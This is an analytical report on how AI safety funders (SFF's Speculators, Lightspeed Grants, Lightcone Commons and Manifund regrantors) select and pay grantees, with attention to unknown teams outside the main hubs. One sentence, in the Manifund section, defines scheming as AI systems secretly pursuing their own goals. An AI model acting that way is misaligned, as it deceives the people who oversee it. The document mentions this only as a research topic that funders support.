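With a multiplier of 3, a Speculator gets back the full cost of a grant if the evaluators value it at a third of that cost. But the multiplier depends on how much Tallinn chooses to put back. If he restores exactly what the Speculators spent, a Speculator's budget grows only if the evaluators value their grants more highly per dollar than average. Suppose two Speculators gave $50,000 each, and the evaluators value one grant at $40,000 and the other at $20,000. Tallinn restores $100,000, which makes the multiplier about 1.67. The first Speculator gets back about $67,000, a gain of $17,000, and the second gets back about $33,000, a loss of the same amount.

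Some Speculators also serve as evaluators, and SFF leaves out their opinions when it values their own grants. SFF describes all these rules as its default practice and reserves the right to change them.

### What the formula rewards

SFF points out that Alice's best strategy for getting a larger budget is to back projects that the next round's evaluators will value highly. The effect on unknown teams can only be inferred, because SFF has not published how Speculators' budgets have changed or which kinds of grants increased them.

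The formula could help an unknown team because it does not include reputation. A Speculator who finds a good project in Lagos gains as much as one who backs an equally good project in Berkeley. The early money also gives the team a few months to produce something before evaluators review the project. Evaluators change from round to round, so it is harder for Speculators to choose projects to suit particular evaluators' tastes.

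However, the formula could hurt in at least two ways. First, the cap of $1 per dollar makes long shots unattractive. Suppose Alice finds a project that the evaluators will either rate at the very top or consider worthless. With a multiplier of 3, she can get back at most $150,000 on $50,000, so she needs a one-in-three chance of success just to keep her budget level on average. Many first projects by unknown people probably have worse odds, and evaluators might overlook even a brilliant one.

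The formula also doesn't account for what would have happened without the grant. If Alice gives $50,000 to a famous institute that is certain to win $1 million in the main round, SFF deducts the $50,000 from the award, so the institute ends up with no more money, but Alice still gets full credit. If she gives the same amount to a team that would otherwise have closed, and the evaluators like both equally, she gets no more credit. The safest way to build up a budget is therefore to pay advances to likely winners, and established organizations are the easiest winners to predict.

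These incentives are weaker than they would be if Alice could keep the money. SFF explicitly allows Speculators to spend some or all of their budgets on projects the evaluators are unlikely to value, so a Speculator who cares about a neglected region can fund projects there until the budget runs out. But a Speculator who does this often will have less and less to give, while colleagues with more conventional taste will have more.

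The first list of speculation grants, from 2022, shows that some Speculators funded projects far from the main hubs. It includes $30,000 for AddisCoder, which teaches programming in Ethiopia, and $10,000 for the MISE Foundation in Ghana, though neither was an AI safety project.

### The entry requirement and the 95% figure

A speculation grant also guarantees an application a place in the main round. Evaluators can add an application without one, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare. For the 2026 main round, Speculators had until May 6, two weeks after the application deadline, to let applicants in.

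SFF also says that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". This figure covers only the applications that were evaluated, but Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, misreads it and says that SFF awards the grants "automatically to over 95% of applicants". If that were true, the requirement would be little more than a formality.

SFF's statement is about applications that were evaluated, and an application normally needs a speculation grant to be evaluated. Suppose 1,000 teams apply, Speculators approve 190 of them, and evaluators add another 10. Then 95% of the 200 applications in the round have a speculation grant, but only 19% of all applicants received one. The 95% figure could be the same whether Speculators rejected almost everyone or almost no one. Some applicants are clearly rejected, since SFF promises in its rules to notify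 everyone who applied for a speculation grant and did not get one.

The 2025 results are consistent with this reading. The list shows a speculation grant for 82 of the 88 awards (93%). It leaves out applicants who won nothing in the main round, so it cannot show how many people the Speculators rejected.

Applicants who get into the main round have good odds. SFF made 88 awards from about 120 proposals in 2025 (73%) and 115 from about 200 in 2026 (58%). For an unknown team, convincing a single Speculator may therefore be the hardest part. A team that fails will not learn why, because SFF gives feedback only to applicants who win an award in the main round.

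### Who may apply

SFF can recommend money for charities in any country except those the United States treats as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Companies, however, normally have to be in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, though SFF may make exceptions for those that accept stricter conditions, such as a stronger commitment to open-source development.

Individuals and unregistered groups must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, paid individuals directly. A researcher in Nairobi with no legal entity has to persuade a sponsor before any Speculator reads the application.

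Individuals can still receive funding under this requirement by going through an organization. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell received money for their research through Lightcone Infrastructure, and James Payor received money for his through the Good Forever Foundation. Ashgro, an organization that sponsors many AI safety projects, received all or part of eight awards that year.

Several teams outside the main hubs also received their money through sponsors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, received the award for the ILINA Program, which trains and supports AI safety researchers in Nairobi. The Singapore AI Safety Hub used a sponsor in 2025 but had its own legal entity by 2026, when it also received the money for another project, Neo Research. A registered group can thus make it easier for another team in the same city to receive a grant.

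### How much applicants receive

The 2025 list includes 82 speculation grants totaling $7.67 million. The full total was probably higher, because the list omits grants to projects that won nothing in the main round. The listed grants ranged from $10,000 to $520,000, with a median of $40,000 and a mean of about $94,000. Sixty-four were below $150,000, so most were small by this report's measure.

Many of the recipients were not small, though. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism got a speculation grant of $20,000 and then a total award of $783,000. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, also got $20,000 and then $754,000. It is unlikely that either urgently needed $20,000. More plausibly, a Speculator wanted to get them into the main round without spending more of the budget than necessary. If so, the low median partly reflects small grants made only to get organizations into the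 main round, and is a weaker indication of how many new projects SFF keeps going.

For a team outside the main hubs, a speculation grant can lead to much larger awards. The Singapore AI Safety Hub's $30,000 grant led to an award of $336,000 in 2025. In 2026 the hub won $474,000 plus a matching pledge of up to $496,000, which Tallinn will pay only if the hub raises money from other donors. The ILINA Program won $121,000 and a pledge of up to $459,000 in 2026, so almost four fifths of its award depends on finding other donors. Applicants choose whether to seek such pledges, and in 2025 those who did got a boost in the algorithm, but a pledge is worth less to a team that knows few other donors.

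Other 2026 recipients outside the hubs included the French Center for AI Safety, with $145,000 and a pledge of up to $53,000, Good Ancestors Policy in Australia, with $532,000, and PauseAI Deutschland, a German campaign group, with $38,000. Most of the teams SFF funds outside the hubs are formal organizations. Few of the listed grants resemble the Long-Term Future Fund's stipends for people trying out their first project.

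### Where the Speculators work

Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the Speculators, who may remain anonymous. As of February 2025, 18 of the roughly 40 had agreed to let SFF publish their names. The list does not include their workplaces, but several are well known in the San Francisco Bay Area. They include Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley are also on the list.

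Others work outside the hubs as defined here. Bálint Gyevnár lists an address at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Roman Yampolskiy has a research group in Louisville, Kentucky, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lives in New York. None of the 18 is known mainly for work in Africa, Asia or Latin America, but more than half of the Speculators are anonymous, and some of them may know these regions well.

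Six of the 18 listed Speculators publish an email address, so a team without contacts can write to them. Five of the nine evaluators SFF named in 2025 for its main round were also on the public list of Speculators: Gyevnár, Mowshowitz, Soares, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson. A team that impresses one of them may therefore gain both a quick grant and an evaluator who already knows its work.

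## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

In June 2023 Oliver Habryka launched Lightspeed Grants, which offered a shorter application form and faster decisions than most funders. Habryka had spent more than five years making grants at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and SFF, and thought that slow decisions were especially bad for small experiments. A team that needs a month to test an idea but waits three months for each funding decision spends most of its time waiting. Donors added to the delay through what Habryka called "donor-chicken", where each waits to see whether another will pay first.

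Habryka's Berkeley nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran Lightspeed, and Jaan Tallinn was Lightspeed's main funder. Lightspeed used SFF's S-Process to divide the money but had its own evaluators.

### A form for one evening

Habryka estimated that the form would take one to two hours. Applicants explained their project, why they were suited to it and roughly how they would spend the money, and they could edit their answers after submitting. They could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals and projects without a legal entity could apply because Hack Club Bank, a service that sponsors small projects for a fee, would act as their fiscal sponsor if they won a grant. SFF, by contrast, requires such applicants to find a sponsor first.

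Lightcone also held a weekly video call where applicants could fill in the form and ask questions. The call ran from noon to 2 p.m. in California, so it started at 8 p.m. in Lagos and 12:30 a.m. in Delhi.

Most applicants would hear back within 60 days. Those who needed a faster answer could tick a box to be considered for a "venture grant" and get a response within 14 days. SFF's Speculators made these fast grants from their existing budgets. When a commenter complained that effective altruist organizations often missed their own deadlines, Habryka called the criticism fair and expressed confidence about the 60 days, but warned that responding within 14 might mean rejecting many applicants.

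About five evaluators would judge the applications in the main round. Lightcone and the funders chose them partly for their general reasoning ability and partly for their networks, including contacts among applicants and referees.

### Six hundred applications

Lightspeed received about 600 applications. The default requests totaled about $150 million and the maximum requests about $350 million, against a planned budget of $5 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard of earlier SFF rounds and LTFF grants, and thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. But he expected to give away only $5 million to $10 million in total.

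The round was therefore short of both money and reviewers' time. Many of the good applications Habryka missed probably came from strangers, since familiar applicants take less time to assess.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended through its own process in the same half-year. SFF published both sets of grants in one list, which includes 95 Lightspeed grants ranging from $1,000 to $493,000. Of these, 73 were below $150,000. The median was $54,900, about twice the LTFF's usual median and half of SFF's. Roughly 16% of applications succeeded, a much smaller share than at the LTFF.

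Five of the grants were smaller than the $5,000 minimum request. These were presumably partial awards, which the S-Process allows.

Lightspeed made its awards in two tranches. The first came to about $5.7 million, close to the original budget. Another 27 recipients got money only from the second, including AI Safety Aachen, a German group that received $3,000. In four cases an earlier speculation grant had already covered the second tranche, so the new money came to about $9.2 million.

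At least seven recipients were organizations outside the hubs:

| Recipient | Location | Lightspeed grant |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | Israel | $339,900 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | Czech Republic | $231,500 |
| Epistea | Czech Republic | $229,000 |
| Effective Altruism Sweden | Sweden | $126,600 |
| ENAIS, a European AI safety network | several countries | $55,000 |
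| EffiSciences | France | $10,000 |
| AI Safety Aachen | Germany | $3,000 |

Together they received $995,000, about a tenth of the total. The true share for non-hub projects is probably higher, because the list identifies many individuals only by a surname and a few words, such as "Bhatt AI Safety Research". For 68 of the 95 grants, the list has a placeholder instead of a purpose. The names include no recognizable African or Latin American organization, but some of the individuals may have lived in those regions.

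### An answer that never arrived

More than 200 applicants chose to be considered for a fast grant and, if they didn't get one, for the main round. On July 29, at least 23 days after they had applied, Lightspeed emailed all of them to say that the period for fast grants had ended. It said it would probably make a final decision on August 14 and promised money by the end of August.

One of these applicants wanted to monitor wastewater in an area without a central sewer system, such as Nigeria. The project was for disease surveillance rather than AI safety, but it went through the same process. The applicant received no answer in August and several months later commented under Lightspeed's public announcement, guessing that the answer was no but unsure whether the silence was an oversight. Habryka checked the records and found that an email Lightspeed sent on August 8 had bounced, then apologized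 and passed on its contents privately.

Nothing on the published list resembles the project, so the email was presumably a rejection. Lightspeed had written it 33 days after the deadline, within the promised 60, but for the applicant a two-week process had turned into a wait of several months. An applicant in Berkeley whose email bounced would probably have heard from other applicants that the decisions were out, and might have known somebody at Lightcone to ask.

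### What an easy form costs the funder

A short application form saves applicants a lot of time. If 600 people each spend two hours on it, they spend 1,200 hours in total, compared with 6,000 hours for a form that takes ten hours. But a short form also attracts people who would not have filled in a longer one, and evaluators have to read their applications too. At half an hour per application, 600 applications take 300 hours to read, or 60 hours for each of five evaluators.

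In half an hour, an evaluator can understand a simple plan but can rarely establish whether a stranger is able to carry it out. An application that takes two hours to write contains little evidence about that, so the quickest way to find out is to ask someone the evaluator already trusts. If the evaluator and the applicant have a friend in common, one message may be enough. For a team in Nigeria, the evaluator may first have to find someone who knows the field there, and then decide whether to believe them. Lightspeed's choice of evaluators with wide networks made sense for this workload, but it helped most with applicants inside those networks.

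ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs for projects of many kinds, has had the same trouble. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it funded 42 of 654 applications, and some good ideas went unfunded because Alexander could not evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he told unsuccessful applicants that he had sometimes failed to find the right evaluator to confirm that they were legitimate, and that he had passed on several AI alignment proposals he could not fully evaluate.

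Longer application forms would not help much, because a stranger's claims would still be hard to check and evaluators may not read long applications in full, as happened at SFF.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone had hoped to run more Lightspeed rounds, but its next program for outside applicants came three years later. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a permanent platform for funders, open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money. Once they lock in their final amounts, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone will bar any who don't.

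In July 2026 the tentative list of funders for the first round included:

- Jaan Tallinn, with $10 million if other funders supplied another $10 million
- Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million
- two anonymous donors, with at least $5 million between them
- the LTFF, which was about to close, and its sister fund, the ARM Fund, with about $2 million each

Each funder or evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can also rank evaluators and let them choose. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so neither gains by waiting for the other to go first. Suppose one has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second then pays the remaining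 $50,000 alone.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the platform as a one-stop shop for donors that complements SFF. He has taken part in four SFF rounds and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, so his opinion is informed but not disinterested.

### The evaluators and their pay

According to Manifund, fifteen evaluators had signed up by November 1, 2026. Four of them, Habryka, Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, are also on SFF's public list of Speculators. Caleb Parikh led the LTFF, and Lowe Lundin runs its successor. The other nine include Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. A team that SFF and the LTFF have already rejected will therefore be judged by some of the same people again, though it needs only one of the fifteen to like its plan. Lundin, formerly of the Astralis Foundation, probably knows the most about teams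 in Asia.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. Lightcone keeps 3%, and the evaluators get 2% of the money they direct. On a $45 million round, the evaluators' share would be at most $900,000, or $60,000 each if split equally. The real figure is lower because the largest funders pay reduced fees and Lightcone waived its fees for the LTFF.

Paid evaluators should be able to give more time than SFF's volunteer Speculators. But an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to two organizations or to fifty individuals, and fifty individuals take far more work to vet. Evaluators who care about small projects may do that work anyway.

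### Which applications get read

The application has only four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says it takes a few minutes, but making a good case seems likely to take longer. Applicants can keep editing afterwards. They don't need a legal entity or a sponsor, because Lightcone will sponsor individuals whose work counts as charitable. Some funders can also pay for work that doesn't count as charitable.

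Some people do not have to apply, because Lightcone imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend any person or organization in the world. A few specialized funds also send their applicants to the platform, including the Epistemics Fund, which is sponsored by the nonprofit Ought. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, the fund's applicants also enter the standard round automatically.

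This is an improvement for a team that knows no funders, because one document reaches many donors and the team doesn't need to know which of them might be interested. It also doesn't have to persuade a Speculator first, as it normally would at SFF.

However, no evaluator has to read any particular application, so evaluators can keep to subjects they know and ignore the rest. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 in each later round. If there were 1,000 applications, even 50 hours would allow only three minutes for each.

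A screening team at Lightcone reads every application when it arrives and gives it ratings of one to five stars to help evaluators choose. A commenter on the launch post asked whether the staff would in effect become pre-evaluators, steering money by their own criteria. The worry seems reasonable, especially for applicants the evaluators haven't heard of, since a low rating may be the only thing an evaluator notices about them.

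Each application also gets a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a text was written by AI. Evaluators can decide how to interpret the score. If they treat a high score as a sign of carelessness, they may miss good applicants who used AI to improve their English.

Evaluators in later rounds will be able to see comments that others chose to share about earlier applications. This could ease adverse selection, because an evaluator could see whether others had rejected a project or never looked at it. It could also make a hasty first judgment harder to overcome, especially for an unknown team, which may never learn of a bad comment that a well-known team could correct by talking to people.

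*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* gives applicants some idea of what one grantmaker, whom a private donor brought onto the platform, looks for. The grantmaker has doubts about academics who haven't considered the arguments that misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic, or who disagree with them, and is skeptical of field-building without a clear direction. A new group in a city with no AI safety organizations would need to explain what its members will go on to do, and a general introductory course might not be enough.

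### Direct grantors

Like SFF, the platform has a faster route for projects that cannot wait for a round. A funder can give a budget to a "direct grantor", who makes grants immediately. The funder decides how much checking each grant needs, from a personal review to none.

If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. SFF adjusts its Speculators' budgets by formula, but here the funder decides. Habryka encourages funders to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well and to refund part of the grant when a project narrowly fails to win funding. If funders follow this advice, backing an unknown team could be less risky.

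Funders can invite anyone as a direct grantor. A donor who cares about Southeast Asia could give a budget to someone who lives there and knows the local groups, without persuading the other funders. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round. The eventual aim is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one to two weeks of applying.

### Applicants in India and Russia

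Lightcone accepts applications from every country but warns that sending money to Russia or India, the world's most populous country, is "approximately impossible". Applicants in either country are therefore unlikely to get a grant, however good the project.

An Indian law on foreign contributions makes charitable grants from abroad hard to receive. One person in India replied to the launch post, arguing that the law does not cover payments for services, so Lightcone could hire an Indian researcher under a contract instead of making a grant. Habryka called this a fair point, said that most of Lightcone's experience was with grants, and promised to look into it. The warning was still on Lightcone Commons' application page in November 2026.

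### The first two rounds

Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026. Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November 1 the estimate on the platform's site had risen to about $45 million, more than SFF recommended in all of 2025. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were settled and published a report on the round.

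One recipient, the betting site Manifold Markets, announced a grant of $275,000. The LTFF had already backed the site in 2022. Manifold is a company, and Lightcone has a separate company that can sign contracts with such recipients.

Much smaller grants may also come through the platform. The Corrigibility Research Fund, another Lightcone program, pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. It ran its first round by email and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500. Manifund reports that the fund was moving its second round to Lightcone Commons, with applications due on October 31.

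Under the original timetable, anyone who missed the August deadline by a day would have waited five months for an answer. A commenter objected that this was slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, and that the average wait would soon fall to about two months. The second round is due to close in mid-December 2026, so anyone who applied a day late will have waited a little under four months by then.

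Lightcone now aims to run a round every month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027 and expects the average decision to take two to three weeks from then on. Successful applicants should get their money within another month, though it can take longer outside the United States.

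## Manifund and its regrantors

Manifund applicants do not have to wait for a funding round, because each regrantor has a budget and can spend it independently at any time. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, started the site in 2023, and it has about two full-time staff. Manifund moved $7.05 million to around 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

Regrantors supplied only part of this money. Other donors use the site to give directly to projects they choose. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million through it in the same ten months, more than all the regrantors combined gave in their 2025 program.

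### From proposal to payment

A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity, which divides it among regrantors, or the donor can pick the regrantors. Donors have no veto over individual grants. Manifund thinks a veto would cost everyone time without making the grants much better. A grant then takes four steps:

1. The applicant posts a proposal on the site, where anyone can read it. It covers the project's goals, the team's record, the use of the money, any other funding and how the project might fail.
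2. A regrantor commits a sum and publishes the reasons.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its charitable mission.
4. Manifund credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money.

Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, but it "strongly" defers to the regrantor's judgment. It looks more closely at grants that regrantors make to their own projects. Individuals can receive money without finding a fiscal sponsor, because Manifund's charity acts as one. Companies may also qualify after extra checks.

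When necessary, Manifund can get the money into the recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. But a proposal from someone the regrantors don't know may be on the site for months before one of them recommends it, and no regrantor has to read it or reply. The LTFF was slow, but it was obliged to answer every applicant.

Everything on the site is public, including names, sums and the regrantors' reasons. This helps applicants without connections, because donors they have never met can find their proposals. For instance, Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research got $9,000 from two regrantors. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff read about the proposal in a forum post by Manifund.

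Public applications also have drawbacks. When Manifund launched the program in 2023, a commenter on the announcement pointed out that they are worse for people with unusual names, because anyone who searches for the name will find the application. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere, such as to the LTFF.

### Three ways a grant starts

In the simplest case, a regrantor funds a proposal posted by someone they don't know. Neuronpedia got its first funding this way in July 2023, when it was an idea for a game and received $2,500. It later became a set of free tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tools, and the LTFF and SFF are among Neuronpedia's later funders. It is the best example of how an open platform can help regrantors find projects they wouldn't find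 through their own contacts.

Regrantors often approach recipients first. At the launch, Manifund expected most grants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. In October 2023 Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has raised more than $2 million. In cases like these the regrantor is already interested before the proposal appears, so a stranger who copies the proposal's format will not get the same consideration.

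A regrantor can also add money to a grant that another regrantor has started. This was common in the 2025 program, although Chen wrote that year that it was rare. Of the 88 funded projects, 25 had more than one regrantor, and those 25 received almost two thirds of the money. Some of these regrantors may have decided on the project independently. But the next regrantor needs to do much less work to agree when a respected researcher has already explained in public why a team is good.

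Manifund's dashboard does not record how each grant began, so outsiders cannot tell how often applicants who don't know a regrantor get funded. For a team without contacts, the main difficulty is getting a first regrantor to fund it, after which more money may come quite easily.

### The 2025 program in figures

Manifund announced the 2025 program with $2.25 million raised and ten regrantors. It says 13 regrantors eventually gave away $2 million. The dashboard shows grants by 14 people between April 2025 and June 2026, though two gave only about $100 each. The table lists the first ten regrantors with their employers at the time. The amounts are sums of the dashboard's rounded figures.

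| Regrantor | Employer | Given |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $450,000 |
| Joel Becker | METR, which evaluates AI models | $351,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | $168,000 |
| Richard Ngo | independent | $120,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, a research center | $100,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | $83,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force | none |
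| Aidan O'Gara | Longview Philanthropy | none |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, an AI company | none |

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, joined later and gave about $215,000 in 38 grants. Others who joined later included Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Chen himself. Nanda and Becker, two of the 13 regrantors, together gave about 40% of the money, so the program depended disproportionately on their judgment.

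Manifund did not say where the regrantors lived, but most of their employers are in the hubs. Google DeepMind, Apollo and Longview are in London, and METR, Constellation and the AI Futures Project are in Berkeley. None of the ten worked for an organization based in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

The program was meant for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Of the 146 grants, 86 were in that range, 54 were smaller and six were larger. The median grant was about $6,500, roughly a quarter of the LTFF's usual median, and the mean was about $13,600. Much of the gap between the mean and median comes from the six largest grants, which made up about a third of the money. The median per project was about $7,500 and the mean was about $22,500.

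The program made two kinds of grants. Some paid for small, concrete things, such as $900 for a student to present a paper at a machine learning conference. Others gave substantial support to organizations the regrantors already admired. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors, 18% of everything the program gave, and Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000 from four.

Lightcone was already well known, but two of the four regrantors who funded it argued that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. A third, Hobbhahn, gave it $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget. He said he had wanted to fund individuals who study scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. He did not say why he had money left. If he could not find enough such people, this would show that a regrantor can run out of suitable contacts before spending the whole budget.

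The dashboard does not give recipients' locations either. The largest grants that clearly went outside the hubs were two to Lyptus Research in Sydney, worth $150,000 together. Apart Research, whose training program has drawn people from more than 26 countries, received $115,000. Other grants that name a place outside the hubs are tiny:

- $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference
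- $5,000 for Safe AI Germany
- $3,000 for a group in Los Angeles
- $502 for someone in China to attend a conference

These are minimum figures, because many grants went to individuals whose proposals have titles like "General Career Support", which don't give a location. But if the program had put large sums into new groups in countries like India or Brazil, some of the names would probably show it.

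### What regrantors are supposed to see

Some donors ask why they should trust part-time regrantors when professional grantmaking organizations exist. Manifund's main answer is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. Someone with a small budget can spend it on the two or three best opportunities they know about. A grantmaker with $30 million to give runs out of obvious candidates long before the money is spent and has to fund weaker ones.

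Manifund adds that any one grantmaker's view is limited by "their networks, geographic locations, and areas of expertise". More regrantors widen that view, and Manifund thinks recruiting them is easier than hiring and managing more foundation staff.

This is a good argument for having many regrantors in different places, but a much weaker one for the regrantors Manifund has had. A researcher in Berkeley may know junior colleagues whom Coefficient has overlooked, but is no more likely than Coefficient to know a promising group in Lagos. In 2025 Manifund did list geographic coverage as something it wanted from regrantors, giving the Bay Area, Washington, London and China as examples. It also advised them that good grants are often "local", meaning grants within a regrantor's own network that larger funders did not know about, which could include a grant to a colleague in the same office.

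The choice of regrantors drew criticism from the start. One commenter on the 2023 launch objected that Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife and a Manifund employee, had a $50,000 budget and little experience, and asked whether Manifund was just picking friends. Chen replied that the two of them needed budgets to test their own site, and invited people to judge Weinberg by her grants. That seems a fair standard, and Weinberg later backed Timaeus, Manifund's most celebrated grant. But it applies only to people who have been given a budget, so a good judge of projects in Nairobi whom nobody at Manifund has met has no chance to meet it.

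Giving reasons publicly does seem to make regrantors more careful. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker writes that he had treated his own donations more like a hobby. As a regrantor, he felt responsible for whether projects happened and did not want to look dumb in front of his professional peers. He also had to choose among projects that did not already have social approval. The fear of looking dumb could work against unknown applicants, though, because a bad grant to a stranger is more embarrassing than one to a famous institute.

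Like SFF, Manifund can reward good judgment with more money, but its staff decide the amounts without a formula. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced in 2023 that Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger would each get another $50,000. Both had been approaching promising people and reading open applications. Rewarding regrantors for reading open applications helps outsiders, and SFF's formula doesn't do this because it ignores how a Speculator found a project.

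Some grants made little use of what regrantors are supposed to be good at. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, picked out three:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, for a project whose details were confidential.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a new publication at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.
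- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organization whose leaders Richardson thought might be too inexperienced for its rate of growth.

Hendrycks disputed his inclusion. Chen noticed that each of the three grants was a large one from a single, very busy regrantor to an organization that already had plenty of money. He stressed that they might still be good uses of money, but complained that donors could have supported such organizations without regranting.

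SaferAI is the exception. Gleave defended the grant by saying that very few groups in the European Union had made progress on AI safety policy, and that this was the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also could not take money from Open Philanthropy. Those are strong reasons for a project outside the hubs to want a regrantor's help, even if Richardson was right about the management.

### The Timaeus grant

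In the summer of 2023, four researchers asked Manifund to fund a six-month test of a new approach called developmental interpretability. Most interpretability research examines a network after training, but they wanted to look for phase transitions, points during training when a network changes abruptly, and find out what structures form at those points. If that worked, researchers might be able to follow a network's abilities as they develop. The four had organized a conference on the underlying mathematics, attended by about 40 people in person and 140 online. They had also applied to Lightspeed Grants and SFF, but reported in their proposal that they had no other funding yet.

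Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, offered money first. Weinberg and Kidd followed, partly because of his endorsement, and Abramovitch also contributed. The total was $143,200, and the team they funded became Timaeus.

The proposal did not say where the founders lived. One of them, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, so the project was at least partly outside the hubs. But the lead applicant, Jesse Hoogland, had been through MATS in Berkeley with Hubinger as a mentor, and Kidd was a co-director of MATS. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, since donors who trusted Hubinger could benefit from what he privately knew about Hoogland. Because of these ties, the grant is no evidence that regrantors can spot talent among strangers. If Murfet had applied from Melbourne with three colleagues who had never been to Berkeley, Hubinger would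 have had much less information about the applicants.

SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and Coefficient granted it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant up to then.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 donors as if they had bought shares in a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from Britain's AI Security Institute. To be cautious, Manifund credited Timaeus with only 20% of the new money and compared that with the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023:

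20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6 million

By this reckoning, the grant alone was worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its entire history.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. Crediting Timaeus with half of the grant would give a multiple of 133, and crediting it with 5% would give 13. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same fraction of itself every year, but ignores how this would dilute early investors. If a startup sells a fifth of itself in new shares in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors keep 0.8³, or about half, of their original stake, so their return would be about 27 times rather than 53.

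A bigger problem is that the $160 million is what Coefficient will spend in the hope of useful research, not a measure of the research Timaeus has done. If a small team had solved an important problem for $100,000 and then disbanded, this method would value its work at nothing. The size of the grant also reflects Coefficient's AI budget, which has grown so fast that almost any organization that started in 2023 and is still raising money will look like a good investment.

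Richardson points to many papers and to talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and thinks the research has confirmed that phase transitions exist and matter. He describes his own understanding of it as shallow, so this is a friendly summary rather than an expert evaluation, but it is more direct evidence about the research than the size of a later grant.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to Manifund. Timaeus had no other research money when the grant arrived, which counts in Manifund's favor, but SFF's larger grant followed within months. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got that money anyway. Hoogland says the early grant let the team start months sooner, and he is "pretty sure" that the public endorsements helped with SFF. A few months' head start and a better chance with SFF are real benefits for $143,000, but they are much smaller than the whole value of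 Timaeus, which the calculation divides among the donors.

The same formula would value SFF's $455,000 at about $24 million. The formula gives every dollar donated in 2023 the same value, so it can't show that being first mattered or that regrantors choose better than SFF's evaluators.

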